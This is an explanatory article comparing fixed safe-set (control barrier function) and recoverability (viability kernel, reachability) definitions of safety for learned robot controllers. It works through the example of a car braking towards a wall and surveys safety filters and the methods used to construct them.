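# Reachable-set and fixed safe-set definitions of safety for learned controllers

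## What it means for a controller to be safe

A controller turns measurements of a machine's situation into commands for its motors, brakes or steering. Engineers used to write controllers by hand, but many robots now use neural networks trained from data. Two definitions of safety are in common use. The fixed-set definition requires the machine to stay inside a set of states that its designers picked in advance. The recoverability definition allows the machine to enter any state from which it can still avoid failure. The two often agree, but a car driving towards a wall can be safe under one definition and unsafe under the other.

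### A car approaching a wall

The *state* is the set of quantities needed to predict what happens next under any given command. For the car, these are its distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. The *action* is the command, here how hard the car brakes, from 0 to 10 m/s². A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that picks an action for each state. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this car with these brakes as a test case. It simulates the car in steps of a tenth of a second, though the calculations are simpler in continuous time.

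A car that brakes at a constant rate b needs v/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed on the way, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. With b = 10 that is v²/20. The car can stop in time exactly when

d ≥ v²/20.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 20 metres to stop. Suppose it is only 15 metres from a wall. It has not crashed, and the road between them is clear. But full braking only slows it to 10 m/s by the time it reaches the wall one second later, and every other action ends in a faster impact.

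Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state", which the paper *Inevitable collision states* defines as a state from which a collision eventually follows whatever the system does, given the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a textbook on motion planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall, too close to avoid hitting it. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the region of such states is tiny for a very slow car and very large for a fast one. These states need not be close to an obstacle. LaValle also describes a small aeroplane flying into a cave full of winding corridors, where it may have no manoeuvre left that avoids a crash. In that case, every state inside the cave is an inevitable collision state, and so is every state outside from which the plane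 can no longer avoid going in.

### Not crashed, chosen as safe, able to stop

The *failure set* contains the states that count as failure in themselves. For the car, these are the states with d < 0, if d already includes a small allowance for the bumper. All other states form the *constraint set*, d ≥ 0, in which the car has not crashed. This set is easy to write down and check, but it contains the state at 15 metres and 20 m/s, from which the car cannot stop in time. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the similar example of a drone in clear air flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action can break no constraint now and still lead to a state from which catastrophe is unavoidable.

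A controller that looks only a short way ahead can still miss its last chance to avoid a crash. Yang and colleagues gave the car a planner that minimized braking, with the only constraint being that the car not crash within the next few time steps. With a short look-ahead, the car hit the wall from some starting states where it could still have stopped. With a look-ahead of ten steps, or one second, it avoided nearly all of those crashes.

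A set is *control-invariant* if, from each of its states, some allowed action keeps the system in the set. The constraint set is not control-invariant, because no allowed action keeps the car in it when d = 0 and the speed is above zero. The set "at least five metres from the wall" is not control-invariant either, since a car that is exactly five metres away and still moving will leave the set however hard it brakes.

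Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a designer might choose the safe set d ≥ kv² for some number k. When the car brakes at rate b, the margin d − kv² changes at the rate v(2kb − 1), so a car at the edge of the set can stay in it only if it can brake at 1/(2k) or more. Yang and colleagues try k = 0.5, which gives the set d ≥ v²/2. Braking at 1 m/s² is then enough to stay inside, but at 20 m/s the car has to keep 200 metres from the wall. A smaller k gives a larger set, but the car must brake harder at its edge. At k = 0.05 it must brake at its maximum of 10 m/s², and for any smaller k the set includes states from which the car cannot stay inside. Functions like d − v²/2, whose sign shows whether a state is in the safe set, are used to build barrier functions.

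The set at k = 0.05 is the *viability kernel*, the largest control-invariant set inside the constraint set. It contains every state from which some policy avoids failure forever, and for the car it is d ≥ v²/20. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) derives the same boundary for an arbitrary braking limit and states that every control-invariant safe set lies inside the kernel, which lies inside the constraint set. Hsu and colleagues and Derajić call the kernel the maximal safe set, and Yang and colleagues call it the maximum endlessly feasible region. Finding it takes two lines of algebra for a car on a straight road but heavy numerical computation for most robots.

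Some control-invariant set is nearly always easy to find, but it is harder to find one large enough for the machine to do its job. A robot standing clear of every obstacle can stay clear by never moving, though Hsu and colleagues note that customers may not be satisfied with it. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

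### The two definitions

Let C be the constraint set, and let x(t) be the state at time t when a policy drives the system from a starting state x(0).

Under the *fixed-set definition*, the policy is safe from x(0) if x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0, where S is a subset of C chosen in advance.

Let V be the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one sequence of allowed actions keeps the system in C forever. Under the *recoverability definition*, the policy is safe from x(0) if x(t) ∈ V for all t ≥ 0.

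A controller is safe under the fixed-set definition if it keeps the system inside a chosen region S, and under the recoverability definition if it never lets the system reach a state from which it cannot recover. The two definitions are identical if the designer chooses S = V, where V is the set of recoverable states.

The two definitions give different results for the hand-chosen set d ≥ v²/2. One example is a policy that always brakes at 5 m/s², half the car's maximum, and starts at 20 m/s from three distances.

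| Starting distance | What happens | Fixed set d ≥ v²/2 | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | Stops 210 m from the wall | Safe | Safe |
| 50 m | Stops 10 m from the wall | Unsafe from the start | Safe |
| 30 m | Hits the wall at 10 m/s after 2 s | Unsafe from the start | Unsafe after about 1.2 s |

The car stops from 50 metres away with room to spare, but the fixed-set definition still classifies it as unsafe because the set is cautious. Some designers will gladly accept this, because checking d ≥ v²/2 requires knowing only that the brakes can provide a deceleration of at least 1 m/s².

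When the car starts 30 metres from the wall, every state it passes through in the first 1.2 seconds is recoverable, because harder braking would prevent the crash, but this policy never brakes harder. A state is recoverable if some sequence of actions would avoid the crash, even if the policy in use would not take those actions. The car crosses the boundary of the recoverable set ten metres from the wall, still travelling at about 14 m/s. Under this definition, the violation occurs at that point, about 0.8 seconds before impact.

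If a policy never crashes over unlimited time and with no outside disturbance, it also satisfies the recoverability definition, because following the policy is itself a way to stay safe from every state it reaches. Under these conditions, the recoverability definition is no stricter than "never fail", but it identifies a failure earlier, at the last moment when someone could still prevent it.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

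The term "reachable set" has two opposite uses. The *forward reachable set* contains the states a system can reach from given starting states; *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) defines it for a fixed length of time. When the system follows a particular policy, the set contains the states it can reach under that policy. For the half-braking car that starts at 50 metres, the set is a curve from (50 m, 20 m/s) to (10 m, 0 m/s). Uncertainty about the starting state would widen the curve into a band.

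The *backward reachable set* contains all states from which failure is unavoidable, which are the states outside the viability kernel. For the car, these are the states where d < v²/20. A policy meets the fixed-set definition if its forward reachable set lies inside S, and the recoverability definition if its forward reachable set does not intersect the backward reachable set.

Papers use the word "backward" inconsistently. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) calls the set just described the minimal backward reachable set. Its maximal counterpart contains the states from which *some* choice of actions leads into a target. The maximal set is useful when the target is a goal, but when the target is a wall, it contains every state in which the car is moving, because a driver who never brakes will hit the wall. *The FABRIC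 Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trained network that is already in charge, so its backward sets describe what that network does, not what a better policy could do. It distinguishes states that must reach a given set from states that may reach it under some disturbance. For the half-braking policy, which needs v²/10 metres to stop, the backward set in this sense is d < v²/10. This set includes the state at 30 metres and 20 m/s, even though harder braking would stop the car in time.

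Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, proves that forward and backward analysis give the same answer about whether a system is safe under *every* possible input. Recoverability, however, depends on whether *some* input keeps the system safe. The minimal backward reachable set, taken over all times up to the horizon, determines whether such an input exists, while the forward version gives no information about this.

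His example is a point that drifts to the right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at up to the same speed. It starts in a box whose right edge is 3 units short of an obstacle. If the obstacle extends 2 units above and below the centre line, the point can always avoid it. If it extends 4 units, the point cannot avoid it from some starting positions. The backward set is a triangle in front of the obstacle, 2 units deep for the smaller obstacle and 4 for the larger, and it touches the starting box only for the larger one. The forward construction misclassifies one safe case and one unsafe case. It can show that each single point of the obstacle is avoidable, but the manoeuvre that avoids one point may hit another.

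### Someone has to say what failure is

Both definitions rely on a person to specify failure, here as d < 0, and neither explains why hitting a wall is bad. Hsu and colleagues leave this step to designers, and their examples are fairly uncontroversial: cars should not drive off the highway, powered prostheses should not force a joint past its range, and drones should not fall out of the sky. The list for a household robot is longer and vaguer. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) has a person state the constraint in ordinary language at run time, which makes the constraint easier to supply, though a person must still do so. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that behaving "as desired" is highly ambiguous, and that methods for verifying a policy start from a precise description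 of the required behaviour.

The fixed-set definition requires a second human choice, the set S, whereas the recoverability definition requires a model of the system, from which the kernel can be calculated. The 10 m/s² in the car example is part of such a model. On a road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the stopping boundary moves out to v²/10, and a car 30 metres away at 20 m/s can no longer stop in time. Hsu and colleagues therefore reject the complaint that safety guarantees promise "absolute safety". A guarantee covers a specified class of failures under specified operating conditions.

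### Why trained policies make the choice pressing

The half-braking policy is a one-line rule, so anyone can work out where it stops. A trained network has no such rule, and its action at 30 metres and 20 m/s is whatever training happened to produce. Manganaris and colleagues list the known weaknesses of these policies: they are hard to interpret, they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and adversarial inputs can mislead them. Derajić writes that, without a separate safety mechanism, the safety of such a policy depends on how well it generalises from the training scenarios to the real environment. Yang and colleagues contrast these policies with planners that solve an optimisation problem at every step, with the constraint written into it. A network only maps states to actions, and early in training it may not satisfy the constraint at all. Safety therefore needs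 a definition that can be applied without examining the policy's internals. The reachable-set and fixed safe-set definitions both qualify, because they refer only to the states the system visits.

Designers usually apply either definition through a *safety filter*, a component that checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would violate the safety condition. For the car, a filter built on the viability kernel would leave the policy's actions unchanged until d = v²/20 and then brake fully.

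Filters of this kind are now added to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) treats the model as a black box and keeps an ellipsoid around the robot's hand from overlapping those around obstacles, with an emergency stop if no action can prevent an overlap. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a function of the robot's state defines a safe set and the filter changes the model's action as little as possible to keep the robot inside it. *VLPSA* (2026) adds a filter without retraining the model and reports better collision avoidance in every case, though the robot did worse at some of its tasks. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* bases safety on recoverability. It uses reachability analysis to train a network that evaluates each proposed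 action, and a second, safety-seeking policy takes over when an action fails this check.

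## Fixed safe sets and barrier functions

A designer who has chosen a safe set still needs a way to keep the machine inside it. The usual tool is a *barrier function*, a function of the state whose sign marks the set and whose rate of change the controller keeps within a limit. For the braking car, the sets d ≥ kv² correspond to the family

B = −d + kv²,

B is negative inside the safe set, zero at its edge and positive outside. Many papers use h = −B instead, so that h ≥ 0 means safe. For the car, h is the actual distance minus the required distance, in metres.

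### Nagumo's condition

In 1942 Mitio Nagumo worked out when a solution of a differential equation that starts in a set must stay there. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his paper from German in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the modern form of the condition, which is that a system never leaves the set h ≥ 0 exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of the set's boundary. The state moves continuously, so it can leave only by crossing the boundary, where h is not decreasing.

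The condition is valid only if the gradient of h is nonzero everywhere on the edge of the safe set. For example, the cube of the car's margin, (d − kv²)³, defines the same safe set, but its rate of change at the edge is zero whatever the driver does, so even a car that never brakes would pass the test.

When the controller has a choice of actions, the condition becomes a question about the actuators: does some allowed action make dh/dt ≥ 0 at each point of the edge? For the car, let a be its acceleration, between −10 and 0 m/s². The distance shrinks at rate v, and v² changes at rate 2va, so

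dB/dt = v + 2kva = v(1 + 2ka).

At the edge this must be zero or less, which for a moving car means a ≤ −1/(2k). Since a cannot go below −10, the set meets Nagumo's condition, and so is control-invariant, only if k is at least 0.05, which is the bound already found for the car.

### From the edge to the whole set

Nagumo's condition puts no limit on what happens inside the set. A controller that obeyed it and nothing else could drive at full speed up to the edge and only then brake. Some earlier barrier methods went to the other extreme and required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. For the car that would mean braking at 1/(2k) from any distance, even with the wall a kilometre away. Ames and colleagues describe the version now in general use, which lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it runs out:

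dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, h = 0, so the inequality reduces to Nagumo's. If every state has an allowed action that satisfies the inequality, h is a *control barrier function*. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. The margin h can then decay no faster than e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

With that choice, the inequality tells the car how hard it must brake. Writing b for the braking rate, so that b = −a, it becomes

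b ≥ (1 − γh/v) / (2k).

At 10 m/s, with k = 0.05 and γ = 1 per second, the car must start braking when its margin falls to 10 metres, which is 15 metres from the wall. With γ = 5 per second, it can wait until it is 7 metres away. The safe set is the same in both cases, and γ only changes how early the controller intervenes. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) explain that a higher γ restricts the policy less but makes the filter more short-sighted.

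The inequality also applies outside the set, where h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the margin has to grow. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because noise or model error may push a system out of the set, and the controller will then bring it back. The car can return only if it can brake harder than it must to stay on the edge. At k = 0.5, staying on the edge takes 1 m/s² of the 10 m/s² available. At k = 0.05, which gives the largest possible safe set, full braking only keeps h constant, so a car that has strayed outside stays outside until it hits the wall.

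Digital controllers act in steps, and the discrete-time condition compares one step with the next:

h(next) − h(now) ≥ −α(h(now)).

In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) also require α(r) ≤ r, because otherwise h could go from positive to negative in a single step. Yang and colleagues use α(h) = 0.1h in their car simulation, so h can fall by at most a tenth of its value per step.

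A set that is valid in continuous time can become invalid in discrete time. The simulation of Yang and colleagues updates the car's position every tenth of a second, using its speed at the start of the step. Braking to a stop from 10 m/s then takes 5.5 metres instead of 5, so a car that starts at that speed exactly on the edge of the k = 0.05 set ends up half a metre past the wall.

### Changing the action as little as possible

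The barrier inequality describes a set of acceptable actions, and the policy may propose one outside it. The standard filter then picks the acceptable action closest to the proposal. In symbols, it finds the action u that minimizes

‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

In many mechanical systems, the action enters the rate of change linearly, as a force or torque does. The constraint is then linear in u, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues note that with one barrier and no limits on the action, a formula gives the solution directly.

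For the car, the filter applies the larger of the policy's proposed braking and the minimum braking required. Suppose k = 0.05, γ = 1, and the car is 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. The margin is 5 metres, so the car must brake at 5 m/s² or more. The filter would raise a proposed 2 m/s² to 5 m/s² and leave a proposed 6 m/s² unchanged.

Ames and colleagues also put the task into the same program, as a second inequality that requires progress towards a goal. They allow this inequality some slack, so that when progress and safety conflict, the progress requirement is relaxed. The filtered action should also vary smoothly with the state, since otherwise the equations of motion may have no well-defined solution. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the action varies smoothly. In discrete time, the constraint may no longer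 be linear in the action. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the filter may then have to solve a small non-convex problem, for which a solver can return a suboptimal answer.

### Three values of k

At 10 m/s the car needs 5 metres to stop. Three choices of k give three different requirements at that speed.

| k | Distance the set requires at 10 m/s | Braking needed to stay inside at the edge | With brakes of 10 m/s² |
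|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 m | 1 m/s² | Valid, but ten times the stopping distance |
| 0.05 | 5 m | 10 m/s² | Valid, with nothing to spare |
| 0.02 | 2 m | 25 m/s² | Invalid |

Yang and colleagues ran a planner with two values of k. At k = 0.5 the car slowed down immediately, while at k = 0.05 it kept its speed for a while before braking. The larger k makes the planner needlessly cautious, but all of its safety guarantees hold.

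At k = 0.02 the guarantee does not hold. A car 2 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has B = 0 and counts as safe, yet full braking only slows it to about 7.7 m/s before it hits. The filter's optimisation problem has no solution in this state because no allowed action satisfies the constraint.

A test drive might not reveal the mistake. Suppose the policy never brakes, and the car approaches from far away at 10 m/s under a filter with k = 0.02 and γ = 1. The filter starts braking 12 metres from the wall, never needs to brake harder than 10 m/s², and stops the car in time. With γ = 5, it starts braking at 4 metres, and even full braking from there would end in a crash at about 4.5 m/s. With a slow α, an invalid set can therefore go unnoticed as long as every test begins far from its edge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that α cannot be chosen freely when the action is limited, and that they set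 theirs by experience without checking that the barrier condition held.

### When the action works through a higher derivative

Braking changes B immediately because B contains the speed. If the designer uses the bare constraint h = d instead, the first derivative is dh/dt = −v. Brakes cannot change speed instantly, so the controller cannot immediately adjust either side of the inequality −v ≥ −γd. The braking rate appears only in the second derivative, so control engineers say that the constraint has *relative degree* two. This is normal in robotics, where constraints usually concern positions and motors supply forces.

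Ames and colleagues describe a remedy, the *exponential barrier function*, which stacks one condition on another. For the car, define

h₁ = dh/dt + p₁h = p₁d − v,

with p₁ a positive constant. As long as h₁ ≥ 0, the speed is at most p₁d, so the car slows as it gets closer and never reaches the wall. Braking does change h₁, so the designer can apply the ordinary barrier inequality to it, with a second constant p₂:

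b ≥ (p₁ + p₂)v − p₁p₂d.

The guarantee holds only if the car starts with both h and h₁ at zero or above. The filter then has to keep the car in the set where both conditions hold. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) shows that Nagumo's condition needs checking only on the part of this set's boundary where h₁ = 0. On the part where h = 0, h₁ ≥ 0 already means that h is not falling.

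Brake limits matter here too, because the required braking at the edge of the set, where v = p₁d, is p₁v. With p₁ = 0.5 per second, the set is d ≥ 2v, a two-second gap, and the brakes are strong enough to maintain it at speeds up to 20 m/s. At 30 m/s it would require 15 m/s², which is more than they can deliver. Below 20 m/s, the straight-line rule is more cautious than necessary, since at 10 m/s it requires 20 metres when 5 would be enough. Ames and colleagues use a set of the same shape for adaptive cruise control, with a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front, and demonstrated it on small wheeled robots following each other in a lane.

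In their harder walking example, a two-legged robot has to land its foot on a stepping stone. This requirement applies only at the end of the step, so it cannot serve directly as a barrier. They instead required the moving foot to stay inside one circle and outside another throughout the step, which guides it onto the stone. Both constraints concern position, so both have relative degree two. In simulation, the robot crossed stones at varying distances while both barrier functions stayed non-negative.

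Liu and Tomizuka proposed a related construction, the *safety index*, in 2014 for robots working near people. As Yang and colleagues explain it, the designer writes the constraint so that positive values mean failure, and adds multiples of its time derivatives until the action has a direct effect. For the car, the simplest index is φ = −d + cv for some constant c, and the safe states are those with φ ≤ 0 and d ≥ 0. The designer can then replace the distance term with a curved one to reshape the boundary. Yang and colleagues tried

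φ = 0.12 − dⁿ + cv

with several exponents. With n = 0.5 and c = 0.23 the set requires about 5.9 metres at 10 m/s and 22 metres at 20 m/s, close to the true stopping distances of 5 and 20. With n = 2 and c = 5 the boundary curves the wrong way. At 20 m/s the set requires only 10 metres, and staying inside it would take braking of 80 m/s². This choice breaks a published design rule for action limits, and in the simulation some states that the index accepted at first did not stay safe.

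A safety index also starts restricting the policy later than a barrier function does. The index has to decrease only when it is above zero, and below zero it only has to avoid becoming positive. In the simulation of Yang and colleagues, the car under a safety index started braking only when it reached the edge, while the car under a barrier function started earlier.

### What a fixed set offers

The condition d ≥ v²/2 is easier to inspect than most other parts of a learned controller, because an engineer can read it, plot it, and debate it with a colleague who knows nothing about neural networks.

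The check also takes little computation. Choi and colleagues attribute the popularity of barrier functions to their simplicity, since each state gives a single linear constraint on the action. The filter can run many times a second on modest hardware because it does not have to plan a whole trajectory.

Ames and colleagues prove that if the set is valid, any controller that obeys the inequality and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the system in the set. They also prove a converse, that if some controller can keep the system in a closed and bounded set with a smooth edge, then the function that defines the set is a control barrier function on it. The barrier inequality therefore works for any such set. Both theorems assume a valid set, and most of the objections concern how to get one.

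### Finding a valid set

The first objection, from Yang and colleagues, is that the definition of a barrier function gives the conditions it must satisfy but no guidance on how to build one. The car is easy because school physics supplies the shape kv². No such formula is readily available for a walking robot or a drone with a swinging load. In 2026, Schoellig and colleagues still described barrier functions as difficult to construct for nonlinear systems in general.

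There are partial methods for constructing h. One, from Ames and colleagues, requires a known emergency manoeuvre and defines h at each state as the smallest margin to failure that the system would have while carrying it out. For the car with full braking, this gives d − v²/20, the best member of the family, without guessing k. Computing h is then the difficulty, since most systems have no closed formula for it and the filter needs its gradient as well as its value. Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* that barriers based on a backup manoeuvre involve infinitely many constraints, and that basic questions about them, such as when the filtered action is continuous, remained open despite their practical success. They extend the theory to cover this case.

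If the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can search for a polynomial h. The search requires certain expressions to be sums of squares, which can never be negative, and this turns an inequality over all states into algebra a solver can handle. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, so the solver alternates between two groups, holding one fixed while it solves for the other. Ames and colleagues report that this produced barriers for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. Other methods fix the geometry first. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) looks for ellipsoids in the state space of a rotating body and checks them with a version of Nagumo's condition that allows for disturbances. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) uses Poisson's equation to build filters for cluttered surroundings. Each of these methods works only for a class of systems.

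The second objection is that actuators have limits, and the case k = 0.02 shows how these limits cause harm. The theory is simplest when the action can be as large as necessary, but real brakes can only apply so much force. Li (2021), in *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis*, writes that constructing a barrier function is challenging in general, and especially when control is limited.

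Several methods now account for actuator limits from the start. Yang and colleagues describe one from 2023 in which a neural network represents the barrier function and a critic searches the boundary of the safe set for states where staying in the set would take more than the actuators can give. The network then trains on these counterexamples. Applied to the car with k = 0.02, such a search would find the state at 2 metres and 10 m/s. Another method they survey, for safety indices, uses a proof that checking for a safe action everywhere on the boundary is equivalent to a sum-of-squares problem.

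The third objection is that barrier functions are too cautious. Li notes that the safe set of a barrier function is typically smaller than the viability kernel. This may not matter in a car park, where k = 0.5 requires only 4.5 metres of clearance at 3 m/s, but it would make the car useless on a motorway. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect with a simulated unicycle that had to pass a round obstacle. The unicycle got past without touching anything from some starting points that their hand-made barrier classified as unsafe. A neural network trained to approximate a safety value function, whose zero level marks the edge of the kernel, classified a much larger region as safe.

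### Barrier functions learned from data

Neural barrier functions are meant to address all three objections, since a network can represent shapes that no designer would think of. The network maps the state to a single number. Training penalises it for classifying a failure state as safe, and for classifying a state as safe when no action there satisfies the barrier inequality. A network that classified every state as unsafe would incur neither penalty, so training also needs examples of states that should count as safe.

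The methods that Yang and colleagues survey differ mainly in where those examples come from. One from 2020 uses safe trajectories recorded from an expert. Another from the same year trains barrier functions and policies together for several robots at once, and refines the actions during testing. A method from 2024 is designed to reduce over-caution. It learns how many steps remain before failure from each state, uses this to label states as recoverable or not, and trains the barrier on the labels. The fixed set then approximates the viability kernel, so the two definitions of safety nearly coincide.

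A learned barrier is harder to interpret than a formula such as d ≥ v²/2, because people can't read the boundary from the network. Low training error shows that the inequality holds at the sampled states, but the theorem requires it to hold at every state. The 2020 method based on expert trajectories extends the result to unsampled states by assuming smoothness. If the quantities involved change slowly enough between states, satisfying the inequality by a sufficient margin at one state ensures that it also holds at nearby states. The number of samples needed to cover the whole space this way grows with the number of state variables. These methods also assume that the controller has access to the state. A controller that receives only camera images would have to apply the inequality in the latent space of a world model.

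### Filters that leave the system stuck or let it drift away

Even a valid barrier can stop a system from reaching its goal, because it enforces only one constraint. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter to a controller that would otherwise bring the system to its goal from anywhere, and gives an equation for where the system can then come to rest. The system gets stuck at a point on the edge of the safe set if the filter's correction there exactly cancels the controller's intended motion. For example, if a robot heads straight for a goal directly behind a round pillar, the filter cancels the controller's forward push and the robot stops in front of the pillar.

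Retuning α or choosing a different barrier function for the same set does not remove these resting points. Some are saddle points, where almost any nudge sends the robot around the obstacle. Others are stable and trap every trajectory that comes near. Mestres and colleagues show that, for systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, saddles outnumber the other resting points by one, so the best case is a single saddle. They also construct an obstacle that creates a stable resting point whichever goal-seeking controller the designer uses, and they find stable resting points even in some convex safe sets, whose boundaries have no indentations.

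The state of a filtered system can also cycle forever or grow without bound, but under mild assumptions, choosing suitable filter parameters keeps the trajectories bounded. In systems with two state variables, it can also rule out endless cycling.

Choi and colleagues study the runaway case in more detail, with a linear system of three variables. The controller sets the acceleration of x₁, the constraint is x₁ ≥ 0, and a third variable follows

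dx₃/dt = ax₃ + 3x₁ + x₂,

where x₂ is the speed of x₁ and a is now a fixed property of the system. Without a filter, the controller steadied all three variables both for a = −1 and for a = 1. With the filter and a = −1 little changed. With a = 1 the filter kept x₁ at or above zero while x₃ grew without bound.

The instability comes from the limit on how fast x₁ may fall. The filter keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ from going negative, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, cannot be negative. Once x₃ is positive, every term on the right side of its equation pushes it up. The unfiltered controller had kept x₁ above zero, but it needed to lower x₁ faster than the barrier inequality permits. The filter therefore prevented no violation and made a stable system unstable. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter on such a system. They also prove that for linear systems with one input, boundedness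 is guaranteed only if the remaining variables settle on their own.

Choi and colleagues' second example is a pole balanced on a moving cart, with a filter that keeps the pole within 60 degrees of upright. The filter kept the pole within that range, but the cart drifted steadily away. Controlling the cart's motion within the limits of the barrier inequality stopped the drift when the rate γ was 10, but when γ was 2 the pole's angle responded too slowly to steady the cart. When they added a motor at the joint and a stability condition to the quadratic program, the pole reached its target angle with the cart under control. All of these results assume unlimited force, and they expect real limits to make the leftover variables harder to steady.

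The cart's drift is only partly a fault of barrier functions. The failure set covered pole angles but not the end of the track, so the recoverability definition would also count the drift as safe. A designer who adds the end of the track to the failure set has to find a new valid barrier in four dimensions: the position and speed of both the cart and the pole.

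## Finding every state from which failure can be avoided

Reachability analysis computes the viability kernel from the failure set and a model of the machine, so no one has to guess a valid safe set. For the car, it would find d ≥ v²/20 without anyone first assuming that the boundary is a parabola. A computer can do this in minutes for a machine with a handful of state variables, but the direct calculation is infeasible with ten.

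### Points of no return

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop viability theory in 1976 to study systems in biology, economics and engineering that must stay within certain limits but can evolve in more than one way. He used differential inclusions, which give each state a set of possible rates of change, whereas an ordinary differential equation gives each state only one. Many futures can therefore start from the same state. For the car, each braking rate from 0 to 10 m/s² leads to a different future.

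The theory's central task is to find the viability kernel, the set of all states from which failure can be avoided. The invariance kernel is smaller and contains only the states from which every possible future stays within the limits. For the car approaching a wall, it contains only the states in which the car is already standing still. A viability kernel can also be empty. For example, a vehicle that can neither stop nor turn tightly will hit a wall if the room is small enough, wherever it starts.

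Kalisiak and van de Panne, in *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, call the boundary of the kernel the viability envelope and describe it as all the "points of no return". Their first example is a rocket that moves only vertically and must land softly. Because its thrust is limited, at each height there is a descent speed above which it cannot slow down in time. No formula gives the envelope for a car on a winding track, so they sampled states at random, tested whether the car could stay on the track from each one, and classified any new state by its nearest sample. This approximation has errors on both sides of the true envelope. Classifying a safe state as unsafe only makes the system more cautious, but classifying an unsafe state as safe can lead it past the point of no return without warning.

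### A value for every state

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. The designer first chooses a margin function that is negative in the failure set and zero or positive elsewhere. For the car this is simply d. The *safety value function* is then

V(x) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of margin(x(t)),

which is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the best possible policy drives it from state x onwards. The viability kernel is the set where V ≥ 0.

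The best policy for the car is full braking, and the margin is smallest when the car stops, so V = d − v²/20. At 20 m/s, V is 30 metres for a car 50 metres from the wall and −5 metres for a car 15 metres away, which would need five more metres to stop. Derajić points out that the difference between the margin and the value is the braking distance, which depends only on the car and not on where the wall is.

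For most machines nobody can write down the best policy in advance. If time moves in steps, though, the value function satisfies a simple recursion:

V(x) = min{margin(x), max over actions of V(next state)}.

V, the smallest margin from now on, is the lesser of the current margin and V at the next state. Because V is defined in terms of itself, the computer starts with V equal to the margin and repeatedly applies the formula to every state until the values stop changing.

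For example, suppose the car's distance and speed v are whole numbers, so that the states form a small grid. In each step the car moves v cells, then either keeps its speed or brakes, which cuts v by one. The table gives the distance the car needs, where V is zero, as computed after each sweep through the grid.

| Speed | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
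| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

At speed 3 the car covers three cells before braking has any effect, so the first sweep raises the required distance from 0 to 3. If the car brakes, its speed in the next step is 2. The first sweep found that speed 2 needs 2 cells, so the second sweep gives 3 + 2 = 5. The second sweep also raises the requirement for speed 2 to 3, so the third sweep gives 3 + 3 = 6. Further sweeps change nothing, because a car that brakes from speed 3 stops after three steps. The values in the final column equal v(v + 1)/2, which is the grid's version of v²/20.

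After n sweeps, the set where V ≥ 0 contains the states from which the car can avoid the wall for n more steps. After two sweeps, this set still includes a car at speed 3 that is five cells from the wall, although that car crashes on the third step. Stopping early therefore produces a set that is too large, for the same reason that a planner with a short look-ahead brakes too late.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a paper on filters for controllers that work from images, uses a discrete-time form of this recursion, whose solution marks out the largest control-invariant set. The starting values matter because the formula has other solutions. For example, a table with −1000 in every cell also satisfies it, but classifies every state as lost. Starting from the margin leads to the largest solution, which describes the kernel.

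### An opponent, and an equation

Wind, a slippery road or another driver can also affect the next state. The recursion then needs one more step, in which a disturbance does its worst after the controller has acted:

V(x) = min{margin(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state)}.

This is a game in which the controller tries to keep the smallest margin large and the disturbance tries to make it small. Derajić lets the disturbance depend on the controller's current action but not on later ones. A guarantee against such a disturbance also holds against any that depends on less information, including ordinary wind. If a gust can push the moving car one extra cell in any step, a car at speed 3, which takes three steps to stop, needs 9 cells instead of 6.

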